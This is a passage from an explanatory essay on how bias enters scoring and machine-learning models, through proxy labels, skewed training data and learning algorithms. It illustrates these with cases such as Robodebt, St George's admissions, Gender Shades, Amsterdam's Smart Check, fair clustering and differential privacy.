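A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, and the researchers didn't test whether the patients the new models favoured would gain more from the programme, which was what the health systems had originally wanted to know.

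### When extra information makes a model worse

Leaving out race did not protect Black patients from the bias in the cost label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that giving a model every available input, and expecting training to filter out the useless ones, can also backfire when the label is a proxy.

Their main example is a model that predicts arrests because nobody can observe crimes directly. Suppose the average person commits 10 minor offences a year. Police make an arrest for one offence in five in Ann's neighbourhood, which they patrol heavily, and for one in ten in Ben's. Ann and Ben were each arrested twice last year. Two arrests is average for Ann's neighbourhood, so the best forecast for her is 10 more offences and 2 arrests. It is twice the average for Ben's, but some of that may be bad luck, so a sensible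 forecast for him might be 15 offences and 1.5 arrests. A model that predicts arrests and takes neighbourhood into account will rate Ann as the greater risk, although Ben will probably commit more offences. Without the neighbourhood data, it would at least rate them equally.

More generally, a builder should drop a feature if, among people with the same other features, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data released by Obermeyer's team. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with only the 128 that described current health, which excluded past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

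This gives builders a partial remedy when they have no better label. But checking the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome, which they lack. For crime, they have to make assumptions about how offending varies between neighbourhoods. In health care, they can measure the outcome for some patients, and a small number may be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that uses the records of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available, to identify the least biased of the three labels in the hospital study.

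### How many false alarms is one missed case worth?

A builder with an excellent label and well-chosen features still has to decide how to weigh different kinds of error. The Californian child protection agency in O'Neil's 2017 essay could make two kinds. It could investigate a family in which there is no serious abuse (a false positive), and at worst take a child from innocent parents. The other error is a false negative, where no caseworker visits a child who is being abused. O'Neil says nobody can train the model without deciding how many false positives to accept for each false negative avoided, but she does not offer a number.

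Call the number *k*, and let *p* be the probability that a call concerns an abused child. Ignoring the call has an expected cost of *kp*, while investigating it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The agency should investigate when

*kp* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

The cut-off is 50 per cent if a missed case is as bad as one false alarm, about 9 per cent if it is as bad as 10, and about 5 per cent if it is as bad as 20.

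Suppose the agency receives 1,000 calls, 83 of them about abused children. Its model correctly assigns a 60 per cent probability of abuse to 50 calls, 20 per cent to 150, 6 per cent to 300 and 1 per cent to 500.

| Calls investigated | Investigations | False alarms | Abused children missed | Best choice if one missed case is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those at 60% | 50 | 20 | 53 | 1 to 4 false alarms |
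| 20% and above | 200 | 140 | 23 | 4 to about 16 |
| 6% and above | 500 | 422 | 5 | about 16 to 99 |
| All | 1,000 | 917 | 0 | more than 99 |

The model is equally accurate in every row, and no amount of extra data would show which row is right. A programmer can also choose a row without noticing. The simplest loss function penalises all mistakes equally, which amounts to setting *k* at 1, and here it would leave 53 of the 83 abused children without a visit. Similarly, if the agency can afford only 200 investigations, it is in effect treating a missed case as no worse than about 16 false alarms, whether or not anybody has discussed this.

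O'Neil's view that the public should set this number has a good deal to recommend it. Knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an expert on how bad it is to investigate an innocent family. But the public is not a neutral judge either. O'Neil points out that the agency will hold far more information about families who are poor or from minorities, or who have been homeless or mentally ill. If those families receive most of the needless visits, other voters may be too willing to accept false alarms. The families need a say of their own. (Whether the error rates should also be equal between groups is a further choice.)

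In his reply to O'Neil, Watney argues that some agencies need to keep a model's exact weights secret so that people can't game it. They could keep the weights secret and still publish *k*.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department gave very little weight to false positives in Robodebt, the debt-recovery scheme that O'Neil criticised. The scheme used a hand-written rule to compare the earnings that people on benefits had reported with what their employers had told the tax office.

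The department had made such comparisons for years, but only to identify cases for closer review. Each year staff reviewed the most suspicious files, contacted the people involved and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. According to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the official inquiry's overview, the department planned to check 866,857 possible overpayments, some about five years old. If people did not explain a discrepancy online, a computer spread their earnings evenly over the period their employer had given, which could be the whole financial year, and calculated a debt from the average.

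In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then leaves her job to study. She claims a student benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$400.

1. She is entitled to 13 × A$600 = A$7,800, and that is what she receives.
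2. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing.
3. On A$1,000 a fortnight, her benefit should have been lower by 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$400) = A$300.
4. The computer therefore finds an overpayment of 13 × A$300 = A$3,900. With the scheme's 10 per cent penalty, the demand comes to A$4,290.

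She owes nothing. Had she earned more before she stopped work, her false debt would have been larger.

This is close to what happened to Deanna Amato, whose test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. Her situation was not unusual. An expert who analysed the department's data for the official inquiry reported on Austaxpolicy that very few people with earnings had a stable income all year. The figure was under 3 per cent for those on youth payments, about 5 per cent for the unemployed and students, and 5 to 10 per cent for parents. A rule that assumed steady earnings was therefore wrong about nearly everyone who had earnings.

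Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", the broadcaster SBS reported. The law tied benefits to what people actually earned each fortnight, because the payments were meant to help them when they had little or nothing. The department's pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so it had good reason to expect that averaging people's income would decide most cases. Its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Its staff deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

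The department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine their rules, and that a public body audit the results.

### Intent, negligence and accident

We can't infer what a designer knew from the harm a design choice caused. Stinson borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is being unaware of a risk one should have noticed. Some people also discriminate on purpose, for instance by drawing election districts to weaken certain voters' influence, while some harms are accidents that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Stinson considers the study of criminal faces negligent because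 plenty of criticism of earlier attempts had been published, but is less sure about the Toronto schools that allocated teachers alphabetically.

The health tool also seems to fall somewhere between negligence and accident. Its makers followed standard industry practice, and the usual test, how well a tool predicted costs, could not have revealed the problem. But researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, and a company that sold health predictions could have been expected to know this too.

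Robodebt looks more like recklessness by at least some officials. In late 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy warned that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people in connection with the scheme, found serious corrupt conduct by two and cleared the other four of corruption. One of the two had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. These findings concern deceit about the scheme and don't establish that anyone wanted to create false debts or is legally liable.

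### What "biased engineer" can mean

People who say that a model's bias comes from its engineer may mean that the engineer was prejudiced, did not know something important or was serving an employer's goal. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

Some evidence suggests that attitudes to other groups affect how much programmers care about bias. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) had 263 programmers in the United States read one of two texts, which argued either that programmers share responsibility for bias in AI or that they have little influence over it. The programmers then rated their intention to correct such bias from 1 to 7. Those who most favoured equality between groups scored about the same after either text, 5.70 and 5.61. Those who favoured it less scored 5.02 after reading that they shared responsibility and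 3.71 after reading that they had little influence.

The experiment shows that attitudes and a sense of responsibility affect what programmers say they will do. However, the participants wrote no code, and some may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. An experiment in which about 400 programmers built models is a more direct test. In the health case, prejudice among the engineers explains little, since they had excluded race and the company helped correct the bias once it knew. Hostility to welfare recipients seems to have played some part in Robodebt, but the Royal Commission attributes that hostility mostly to politicians. Holmes noted that ministers had for years given the impression that welfare fraud was widespread, when the evidence showed very little.

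Ignorance fits the health tool much better. Its makers had a plausible label and a standard test, and apparently did not see what the label left out. Robodebt's designers were also ignorant of a good deal, but they could easily have found it out. They consulted no welfare groups and tested none of the screens on the people who would have to use them.

Robodebt is the clearest case of an employer's goal influencing a design. The government expected its package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The health programmes also aimed partly to reduce spending, which helps to explain why cost seemed a natural thing to predict. Two notorious failures can't show how often each explanation applies, but they suggest different remedies. A better-informed engineer might well have chosen another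 label for the health tool, whereas the Australian government launched Robodebt even though lawyers had already pointed out its main flaw.

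## Bias from the training data

Unlike Robodebt, most modern scoring models are built from training data. People often say that such a model is biased because its data were biased, which can mean at least four things. Labels can record prejudiced decisions, some groups can be almost absent from the sample, outcomes may be known only for people whom somebody selected, and a model's own output can distort the records later used to retrain it.

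### Labels that record prejudice: St George's

In her 2017 essay, O'Neil gives the example of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which automated part of its admissions process and found the results sexist and xenophobic. She explains that the historical data the school used to train the algorithm had the same biases.

In the 1970s the school had about 2,500 applicants a year and rejected three-quarters of them on their written applications alone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, studied how he and the other assessors made this first cut, then wrote a program to imitate them. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would treat applicants more consistently. He kept modifying it until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95 per cent with the selection panel's grades, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial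 in the *British Medical Journal*. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. High scores counted against applicants, and a non-European name could add 15 points, while being a woman added three on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this in 1986 when he walked past the open door of an office where an administrator, William Evans, was using the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking Evans to enter one applicant's details twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would have led to an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which would have led to rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

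Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's law against racial discrimination. The commission's inquiry, published in 1988, found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of roughly 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

O'Neil is right about where the prejudice came from, but nobody trained this program in the sense she describes. Franglen wrote the rules himself, instead of using a learning algorithm to find them in the records, and checked the results against the panel's grades. One could call this training by hand, with the panel's grade as the label and agreement with the panel as the objective. A learning algorithm given the same names, birthplaces and grades would probably have found a similar penalty, so the bias would have had the same origin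 either way. The editorial likewise says that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected what was "already in the system".

The hand-written rules matter more to the question of responsibility because Franglen could hardly have been unaware of rules he had written, whereas someone who trains a model by machine may not know that it marks down foreign names. When colleagues reviewed the program and asked about the rules on names and birthplaces, he assured them that they came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Evans had raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. When Collier confronted Franglen two years later and called the program illegal, Franglen replied, by Collier's account, "It used to be worse".

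More years of grades from the same kind of panel would not have reduced the program's bias against foreign names. The school's test could not reveal the bias either, because the school scored the program on how closely it agreed with the assessors. Removing the penalty for foreign names might well have lowered that score.

St George's was probably not the worst offender. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, where the prejudice was not encoded in a program. IEEE Spectrum argues that the Commission caught St George's only because the code was concrete evidence of discrimination.

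### Groups missing from the sample

The smile detector that missed women's smiles had sound labels but too few women to learn from. The best-known evidence of a similar fault in commercial products comes from Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. They tested three programs that classify a face as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. The programs made these percentages of errors:

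| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Photographs from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained the gap. The researchers looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were good and consistent and the members of parliament had many skin types. The pattern was the same there, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

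People usually attribute these results to training data with too few dark-skinned women. This is plausible, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not check it because the companies had not disclosed their training data. They examined two public collections of faces that developers used as benchmarks, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other. Only 4.4 per cent of the people in the first collection, which the US government had designed to be geographically diverse, were darker-skinned women. A program that misclassified 34.7 per cent of those women and made no other mistakes would still have been 98.5 per cent accurate on that collection, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily have missed the errors, whatever caused them.

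The results for Face++ suggest that something besides missing faces in the training data contributed to its errors. Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men, but it misclassified 21.3 per cent of all women and only 0.7 per cent of men, so nearly all its errors were women classified as men. Some of these errors may come from the threshold for choosing between "female" and "male". Buolamwini and Gebru point out that the companies set this threshold and customers could not change it. Lowering the threshold for "female" would have reduced the errors on women and increased those on men, with the same training data.

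*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) has more direct evidence, because its researchers measured who was in widely used face datasets and then trained their own classifiers. They concluded that imbalance in the data was a main cause of the unequal results. Their remedy both reweighted the data and changed the training objective, so its success doesn't show what better data alone could achieve.

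The error rates in *Gender Shades* are out of date. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which summarises a follow-up audit, reports that the companies updated their products after the study was published and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. Larger gaps remain in face recognition, the task of telling whether two photographs show the same person.

A face recognition model learns to give a high similarity score to two pictures of the same person and a low score to pictures of different people. The system reports a match if the score is above a cut-off. If the training pictures include very few East Asian women, the model gets little practice at telling them apart. It may then give two different East Asian women a score above a cut-off that works for everybody else, producing a false match. *FRTE Demographics*, from NIST, the American standards agency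 that tests these systems, names under-representation in training data as one possible cause of such false matches. Failures to match two pictures of the same person have more to do with photography, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong angle for somebody very tall.

In 2019 NIST found that false match rates in face recognition often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Error rates have fallen greatly since then, roughly halving every two years in some tests. But *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, finds that systems still make more errors on some groups than on others. It describes unbalanced training data as one of several causes, and says nobody yet knows which aspects of people's appearance account for the differences.

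In 2025, police forces across Britain were still searching photographs in the Police National Database with a facial recognition algorithm whose error rates differed widely by race. The National Physical Laboratory tested it and found that, at a lower setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate for black women was 9.9 per cent, Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported. The government said it had since bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. If so, the police had been using a much worse product than they needed to. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)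 that it had learned of the bias only the week before.

### Feedback loops

New photographs can correct a face recognition model because the model doesn't affect what people look like. But a model that directs police patrols affects the crime records it learns from, so new records may only confirm an earlier mistake.

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 2,000 crimes a year. The police have 100 patrols, and each patrol records 10 crimes a year. For no good reason, they send 60 patrols to North and 40 to South, so they record 600 crimes in North and 400 in South. A model trained on these records will estimate that North has 60 per cent of the crime. If the police allocate next year's patrols in proportion to that estimate, they will again send 60 to North and 40 to South. The false gap will stay the same size, and after ten years the police will have 10,000 records that seem to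 confirm it.

Now suppose the police instead move five more patrols each year to whichever district recorded more crime. The split becomes 65 to 35, then 70 to 30. After eight years, all the patrols are in North. South still has 2,000 crimes a year, but none are recorded.

Every record in this example is true, and once the loop has started, it can continue without anyone being prejudiced. The mistake is comparing crime totals from districts that police patrolled unequally. Dividing each total by the number of patrols would reveal the mistake, since each patrol records 10 crimes in either district.

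The example also assumes that twice as many patrols record twice as many crimes. In reality, patrols may run out of crimes that are easy to find. If recorded crime rises only with the square root of the number of patrols, North's share of the first year's records will be

√60 / (√60 + √40) ≈ 55 per cent.

Proportional allocation will then give North 55 patrols the next year and about 53 the year after, so the gap will gradually close. Crimes reported by victims would also weaken the loop, because those records depend less on where the police are. In a real system, the gap may therefore persist, grow or shrink, depending on how crimes are recorded and how strongly people react to the records.

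Another kind of loop changes behaviour as well as records. Replying to O'Neil's essay in Cato Unbound, Julian Sanchez describes a model that predicts which convicts will reoffend, leading courts to give some of them longer sentences. The extra years among other criminals and away from work may make them more likely to reoffend after release. If so, the prediction comes true partly because a court acted on it. The record correctly shows that the person committed another crime, whereas the count of crimes in North was misleading. Finding the mistake would require knowing what the person would have done after a shorter sentence.

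Sanchez concludes that prisons are at fault here, and that shorter sentences for everyone would be a better remedy than adjusting the model. He may be right about the remedy, but the model still influences who suffers the effects of a longer sentence. He also doubts that a regulator could spot such loops by reviewing code before anyone uses it, because many loops arise from several institutions acting on similar scores. This is a good argument against relying on advance approval, but a weaker one against O'Neil's proposal to keep monitoring a model's errors once it is in use.

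### When biased records favour the people they wronged

Police officers choose whom to search as well as where to patrol, and they learn whether somebody was carrying anything illegal only if they search that person. Banks and employers face the same selective labels problem. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove that when those who do the selecting are prejudiced, a model trained on the results can be prejudiced in the opposite direction. They call this bias reversal.

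Suppose that the quality of applicants to a firm is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that groups A and B are equally good. Managers can judge quality in an interview, but they don't write their judgements down. They hire anyone above 50 from A, but because they are prejudiced against B, they hire only people above 70 from that group. The employees from A then have an average quality of 75, and those from B have an average of 85. A model trained on employees' performance and group membership will predict better work from B. If the managers had been more prejudiced and hired only people above 90 from B, the average for B would have been 95, and the model would have rated B even higher.

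The result depends on what the firm asks the model to predict, as the same invented applicants show:

| The model predicts | Cases it learns from | Average for A | Average for B | It favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well somebody performs | People the firm hired | 75 | 85 | B |
| Whether managers hire somebody | All applicants | 50% | 30% | A |
| Performance, counting everyone rejected as 0 | All applicants | 37.5 | 25.5 | A |

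The program at St George's belongs in the middle row, because Franglen built it to predict the panel's grades and not how well students did later. Counting rejected people as zero treats the managers' refusals as evidence of bad work. Rambachan and Roth note that some medical models similarly count patients whom doctors never tested as not having the disease.

Bias reversal also depends on other conditions. The managers must hold B to a higher standard while still recognising who is better within each group. Random mistakes need not prevent the reversal, but stereotypes or a poorer ability to judge people from B might. The managers must also have useful information that isn't in the records. If the firm had recorded each applicant's quality, the model would learn that people who score 80 perform equally well in either group, so group membership would not improve its predictions.

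Bias reversal also requires a fair measure of performance. If managers rate everyone from B 15 points too low, the average for employees from B falls from 85 to 70, and the model favours A again. In this example, underrating them by just 10 points would cancel the reversal. The hiring firm described at the start of this account used managers' ratings as its label, so it could not count on bias reversal to protect applicants from B.

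Finally, the model's inputs must include people's group, or other columns from which it can be inferred, and the model's builders must not have corrected for how managers chose employees. Without information about group, the effect can go in either direction. This complicates the usual advice to remove race and everything that correlates with it, because when the other conditions hold, a model with this information may treat the disadvantaged group better than one without it.

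The model in the example favours B but misjudges both groups. The true average is 50 in each, so it overestimates applicants from A by 25 points and those from B by 35. More prejudice against B makes this statistical bias worse, even though the error helps B's applicants. The same effect can hurt a group that managers have tried to help. If they had set the bar for B at 30, employees from B would have averaged 65, and the model would have favoured A.

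Rambachan and Roth illustrate the theory with data on New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police recorded more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. Officers who are biased against Black pedestrians search more of them on weak grounds, which produces more records but means that searches of Black people turn up contraband less often. A model trained on the results then rates Black people as less risky.

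To test this, the researchers treated officers' stated reasons for a stop as information that the officers had but a model didn't. They then removed half of the searches from the data, in ways that imitated different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice increased, a model that predicted contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while models that predicted whether police would search someone, or would search and find something, put more of them there. The researchers built in the exact form of bias that their theory requires, so the simulation shows that reversal can occur with realistic records, but not that it occurs in New York's.

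### Reweighting the data in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to correct biased data and then tested the result on real people. Its system, Smart Check, scored welfare applications to decide which ones to investigate. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did investigate, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported on the experiment in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model and published the analysis behind the article.

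The model used 15 facts about each application and left out gender, ethnic background and nationality. It learned from past investigations, so its training data covered only people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that staff could use some personal judgement when applying the label.

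Before using the model, the city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts check the cases it flagged. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Westerners. The caseworkers' process had different biases. It wrongly selected women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly select non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones. The model therefore probably did not simply copy the caseworkers' bias in deciding whom to investigate, though they may also have been biased in how they labelled the cases.

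To correct the model, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. Suppose, for illustration, that the data hold 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled investigation worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way. The city could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, and do the reverse for the applicants with the other label. Both groups would then have 50 worthy cases and 50 unworthy ones, and the learning algorithm would have less reason to use other facts as proxies for nationality. (Counting a case 1.25 times has the same effect as making an error on it cost 1.25 times as much, so one could equally describe this as changing the objective function.)

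On the old applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But other differences remained, and some grew. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong.

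In mid-2023 the city piloted the model on all new applications. The bias against migrants did not return, but the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also failed at its main task, since investigations increased but were about as likely to find something as they had been under the caseworkers.

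Investigations increased because the city flagged every application that scored above 0.56, while the model had learned from data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation. If only 7 per cent of new applications deserved it, and they otherwise resembled the training cases, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9 per cent. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher cut-off would have prevented the increase, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of the reversal may have been chance, since the pilot lasted only a few months. The new applicants may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways that no weighting of old cases could have accounted for. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve Smart Check.

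## Bias from the learning algorithm

Amsterdam reweighted its training cases without changing the records, and the new model's mistakes affected a different mix of people. To find out what a learning algorithm contributes to bias, researchers can likewise keep the data fixed, change the procedure and see who gains and who loses.

### One rule for two groups

Suppose the hiring firm has accurate records of 1,000 people, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, which matches the groups' true shares. The learning algorithm can select either of two rules for predicting who will do the job well. One uses feature X and the other uses feature Y.

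| Rule | Right for A | Right for B | Average over all 1,000 people | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 82% | 70% |
| Y | 60% | 90% | 66% | 75% |

A learning algorithm that maximises average accuracy will choose X, whose average accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. For people in B, X is no more accurate than a coin toss, even though the firm's records contain a feature that predicts their performance very well. If the firm gives the two groups equal weight, the algorithm will choose Y.

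Equal weighting isn't obviously right either. Rule X makes 180 mistakes, 80 about people in A and 100 about people in B. Rule Y makes 340, 320 about A and 20 about B. Switching from X to Y means 80 fewer mistakes about B but 240 more about A. Stinson argues that maximising average accuracy is a choice, though researchers often treat it as the obvious goal. It makes more sense when most people cluster around one average than when they fall into separate groups, as they do here.

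The firm faces this dilemma only because it wants one rule for everybody. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) uses the term "aggregation bias" for what happens when a single model has to serve groups with different patterns. A model that used X for A and Y for B would be right 90 per cent of the time for both. But it would need to know each applicant's group, and the law may forbid an employer to use that information.

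### Clusters built around the majority

The same problem can arise without any labels. The *k*-means algorithm sorts people into *k* clusters, and a business might use it to design one advertisement for each cluster. The algorithm starts with *k* random points, called centres, and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the average squared distance between people and their centres.

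For example, a shop might have 90 customers aged 20, 90 aged 40 and 10 aged 60, and be able to afford two advertisements. Grouping the 60-year-olds with the 40-year-olds gives the lowest total squared distance. The centres are then at 20 and 42, and the total is 90 × 2² + 10 × 18² = 3,600. Giving the oldest customers their own advertisement would put the centres at 30 and 60, for a total of 180 × 10² = 18,000. The ten oldest customers therefore see an advertisement designed for someone 18 years younger, while everyone else sees one designed for someone within two years of their own age.

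*Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala, 2020) illustrates the problem with a diagram in which both centres lie close to one group, then measures it in real data. In 48,842 census records, the average squared distance to the nearest centre was up to 15 per cent higher for women than for men. In 13,232 photographs of celebrities, the gap was up to 11 per cent. In 30,000 credit records, the average was up to 12 per cent higher for less educated people. Racial gaps in the census data were much larger, with the average up to four times as high for Asian and Pacific Islander people as for white people.

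Their remedy changes the objective. If *D*(A) and *D*(B) are the average squared distances for two groups, the new algorithm, Fair-Lloyd, minimises whichever is larger:

minimise max{*D*(A), *D*(B)}.

If the shop's two groups are customers under and over 50, this would move the second centre from 42 to about 52. In the real data, Fair-Lloyd made the average distance equal or nearly equal between the two sexes, and between the two levels of education. The average distance over everyone rose by at most 4.1 per cent, and the running time rose by 4 to 8 per cent.

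This remedy takes little computation, but it requires knowing everyone's group. It also doesn't give each cluster the same mix of groups, which some other researchers regard as the test of fair clustering. Whether a large distance from a centre is harmful depends on what people use the clusters for, such as choosing advertisements or deciding where to send police patrols.

### When the likeliest answer is always the same

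Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, tend to recommend popular items too often. Suppose 60 per cent of the films a viewer enjoys are obscure. The system estimates that she has a 30 per cent chance of liking each of ten blockbusters but only a 10 per cent chance of liking any particular obscure film, since few similar viewers have rated it. If it recommends the ten films with the highest estimates, all ten will be blockbusters. Each recommendation is reasonable by itself, but the list includes none of the obscure films that make up most of what she enjoys.

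Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, tested this on film ratings. They divided viewers into three groups by their interest in popular films, and found that many algorithms recommended mostly popular films even to viewers with niche tastes. The ratings were already skewed, because popular films collect most of them. But *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) attributes part of the problem to the algorithms and points out that some amplify the skew more than others.

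The skew can also reinforce itself. Stinson describes systems that rely on what similar users liked, so they can't recommend a new film until somebody has rated it. Popular films get more viewers, more ratings and then more recommendations. Developers can move obscure films up the lists, but according to *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), such remedies don't account for how the bias affects different users. Spreading obscure films evenly across everyone's lists would give those films more exposure, but would not necessarily get them to the people who want them.

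An image classifier can amplify a skew in much the same way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to identify the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the training photographs of cooking. When the model labelled new photographs from the same collection, it named a man as the cook in 16 per cent of those it recognised as cooking.

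For example, suppose a model labels the cook as a man or a woman in 200 photographs, 66 of men and 134 of women, and the cook is clearly visible in half of each group. It labels the clear photographs correctly, including 33 of men. It labels every unclear photograph "woman", because that gives the highest accuracy, 67 per cent. It therefore reports 33 men out of 200, or 16.5 per cent, when the true share is 33 per cent. Randomly labelling a third of the unclear photographs "man" would preserve the original proportion, but only about 56 per cent of the labels on unclear photographs would be right. A model that maximises accuracy will therefore exaggerate the skew whenever it is uncertain.

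Cooking was one of the more extreme cases. Average amplification across 212 activities was 5 percentage points, and fewer than half the activities showed any. In a second collection, where the model identified objects near people, the average was 3.6 points and about two-thirds of the objects showed some amplification. Amplification was larger where the training data were more lopsided.

Zhao and colleagues then added a constraint that pushed the model's overall proportions back towards those in the training data. On test photographs, this reduced amplification by 40.5 per cent for activities and 47.5 per cent for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the share of men rose from 16 to 20 per cent, still well below the 33 per cent in the training data. Even complete success would have left the original imbalance in place, because the constraint was designed only to match the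 training proportions. The models are nearly a decade old, so the figures are better evidence that a model can amplify the bias in its data than of how today's image models behave.

### The cost of privacy

Hospitals and technology companies sometimes train models on records that they must keep private. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one record. If two datasets *d* and *d′* differ by a single record, then for any set of possible models *S*, the training procedure *M* must satisfy

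Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*d′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A small ε means that including or leaving out one person hardly changes the result. The small number δ allows for a slight chance of failure.

Neural networks learn in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm calculates a gradient for every example, the adjustment to the model that would most quickly reduce the error on that example. The usual private training method also shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit (clipping), then adds random noise to their sum.

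Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed how differential privacy affects rare examples. They reduced the number of 8s in the training data of a standard collection of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500, then trained models on the reduced collection with and without differential privacy.

| Training method | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
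|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Private | 77% | 98% |

Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and under 3 for the common digits, because the model had more left to learn about 8s. Clipping gradients to a length of 1 cuts one of length 3 to a third of its size and one of length 12 to a twelfth. A batch of 256 examples also contains only two or three 8s, so noise easily drowns out what the model could learn from them. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on 8s to 93 per cent, and clipping and noise together reduced it to 77 per cent.

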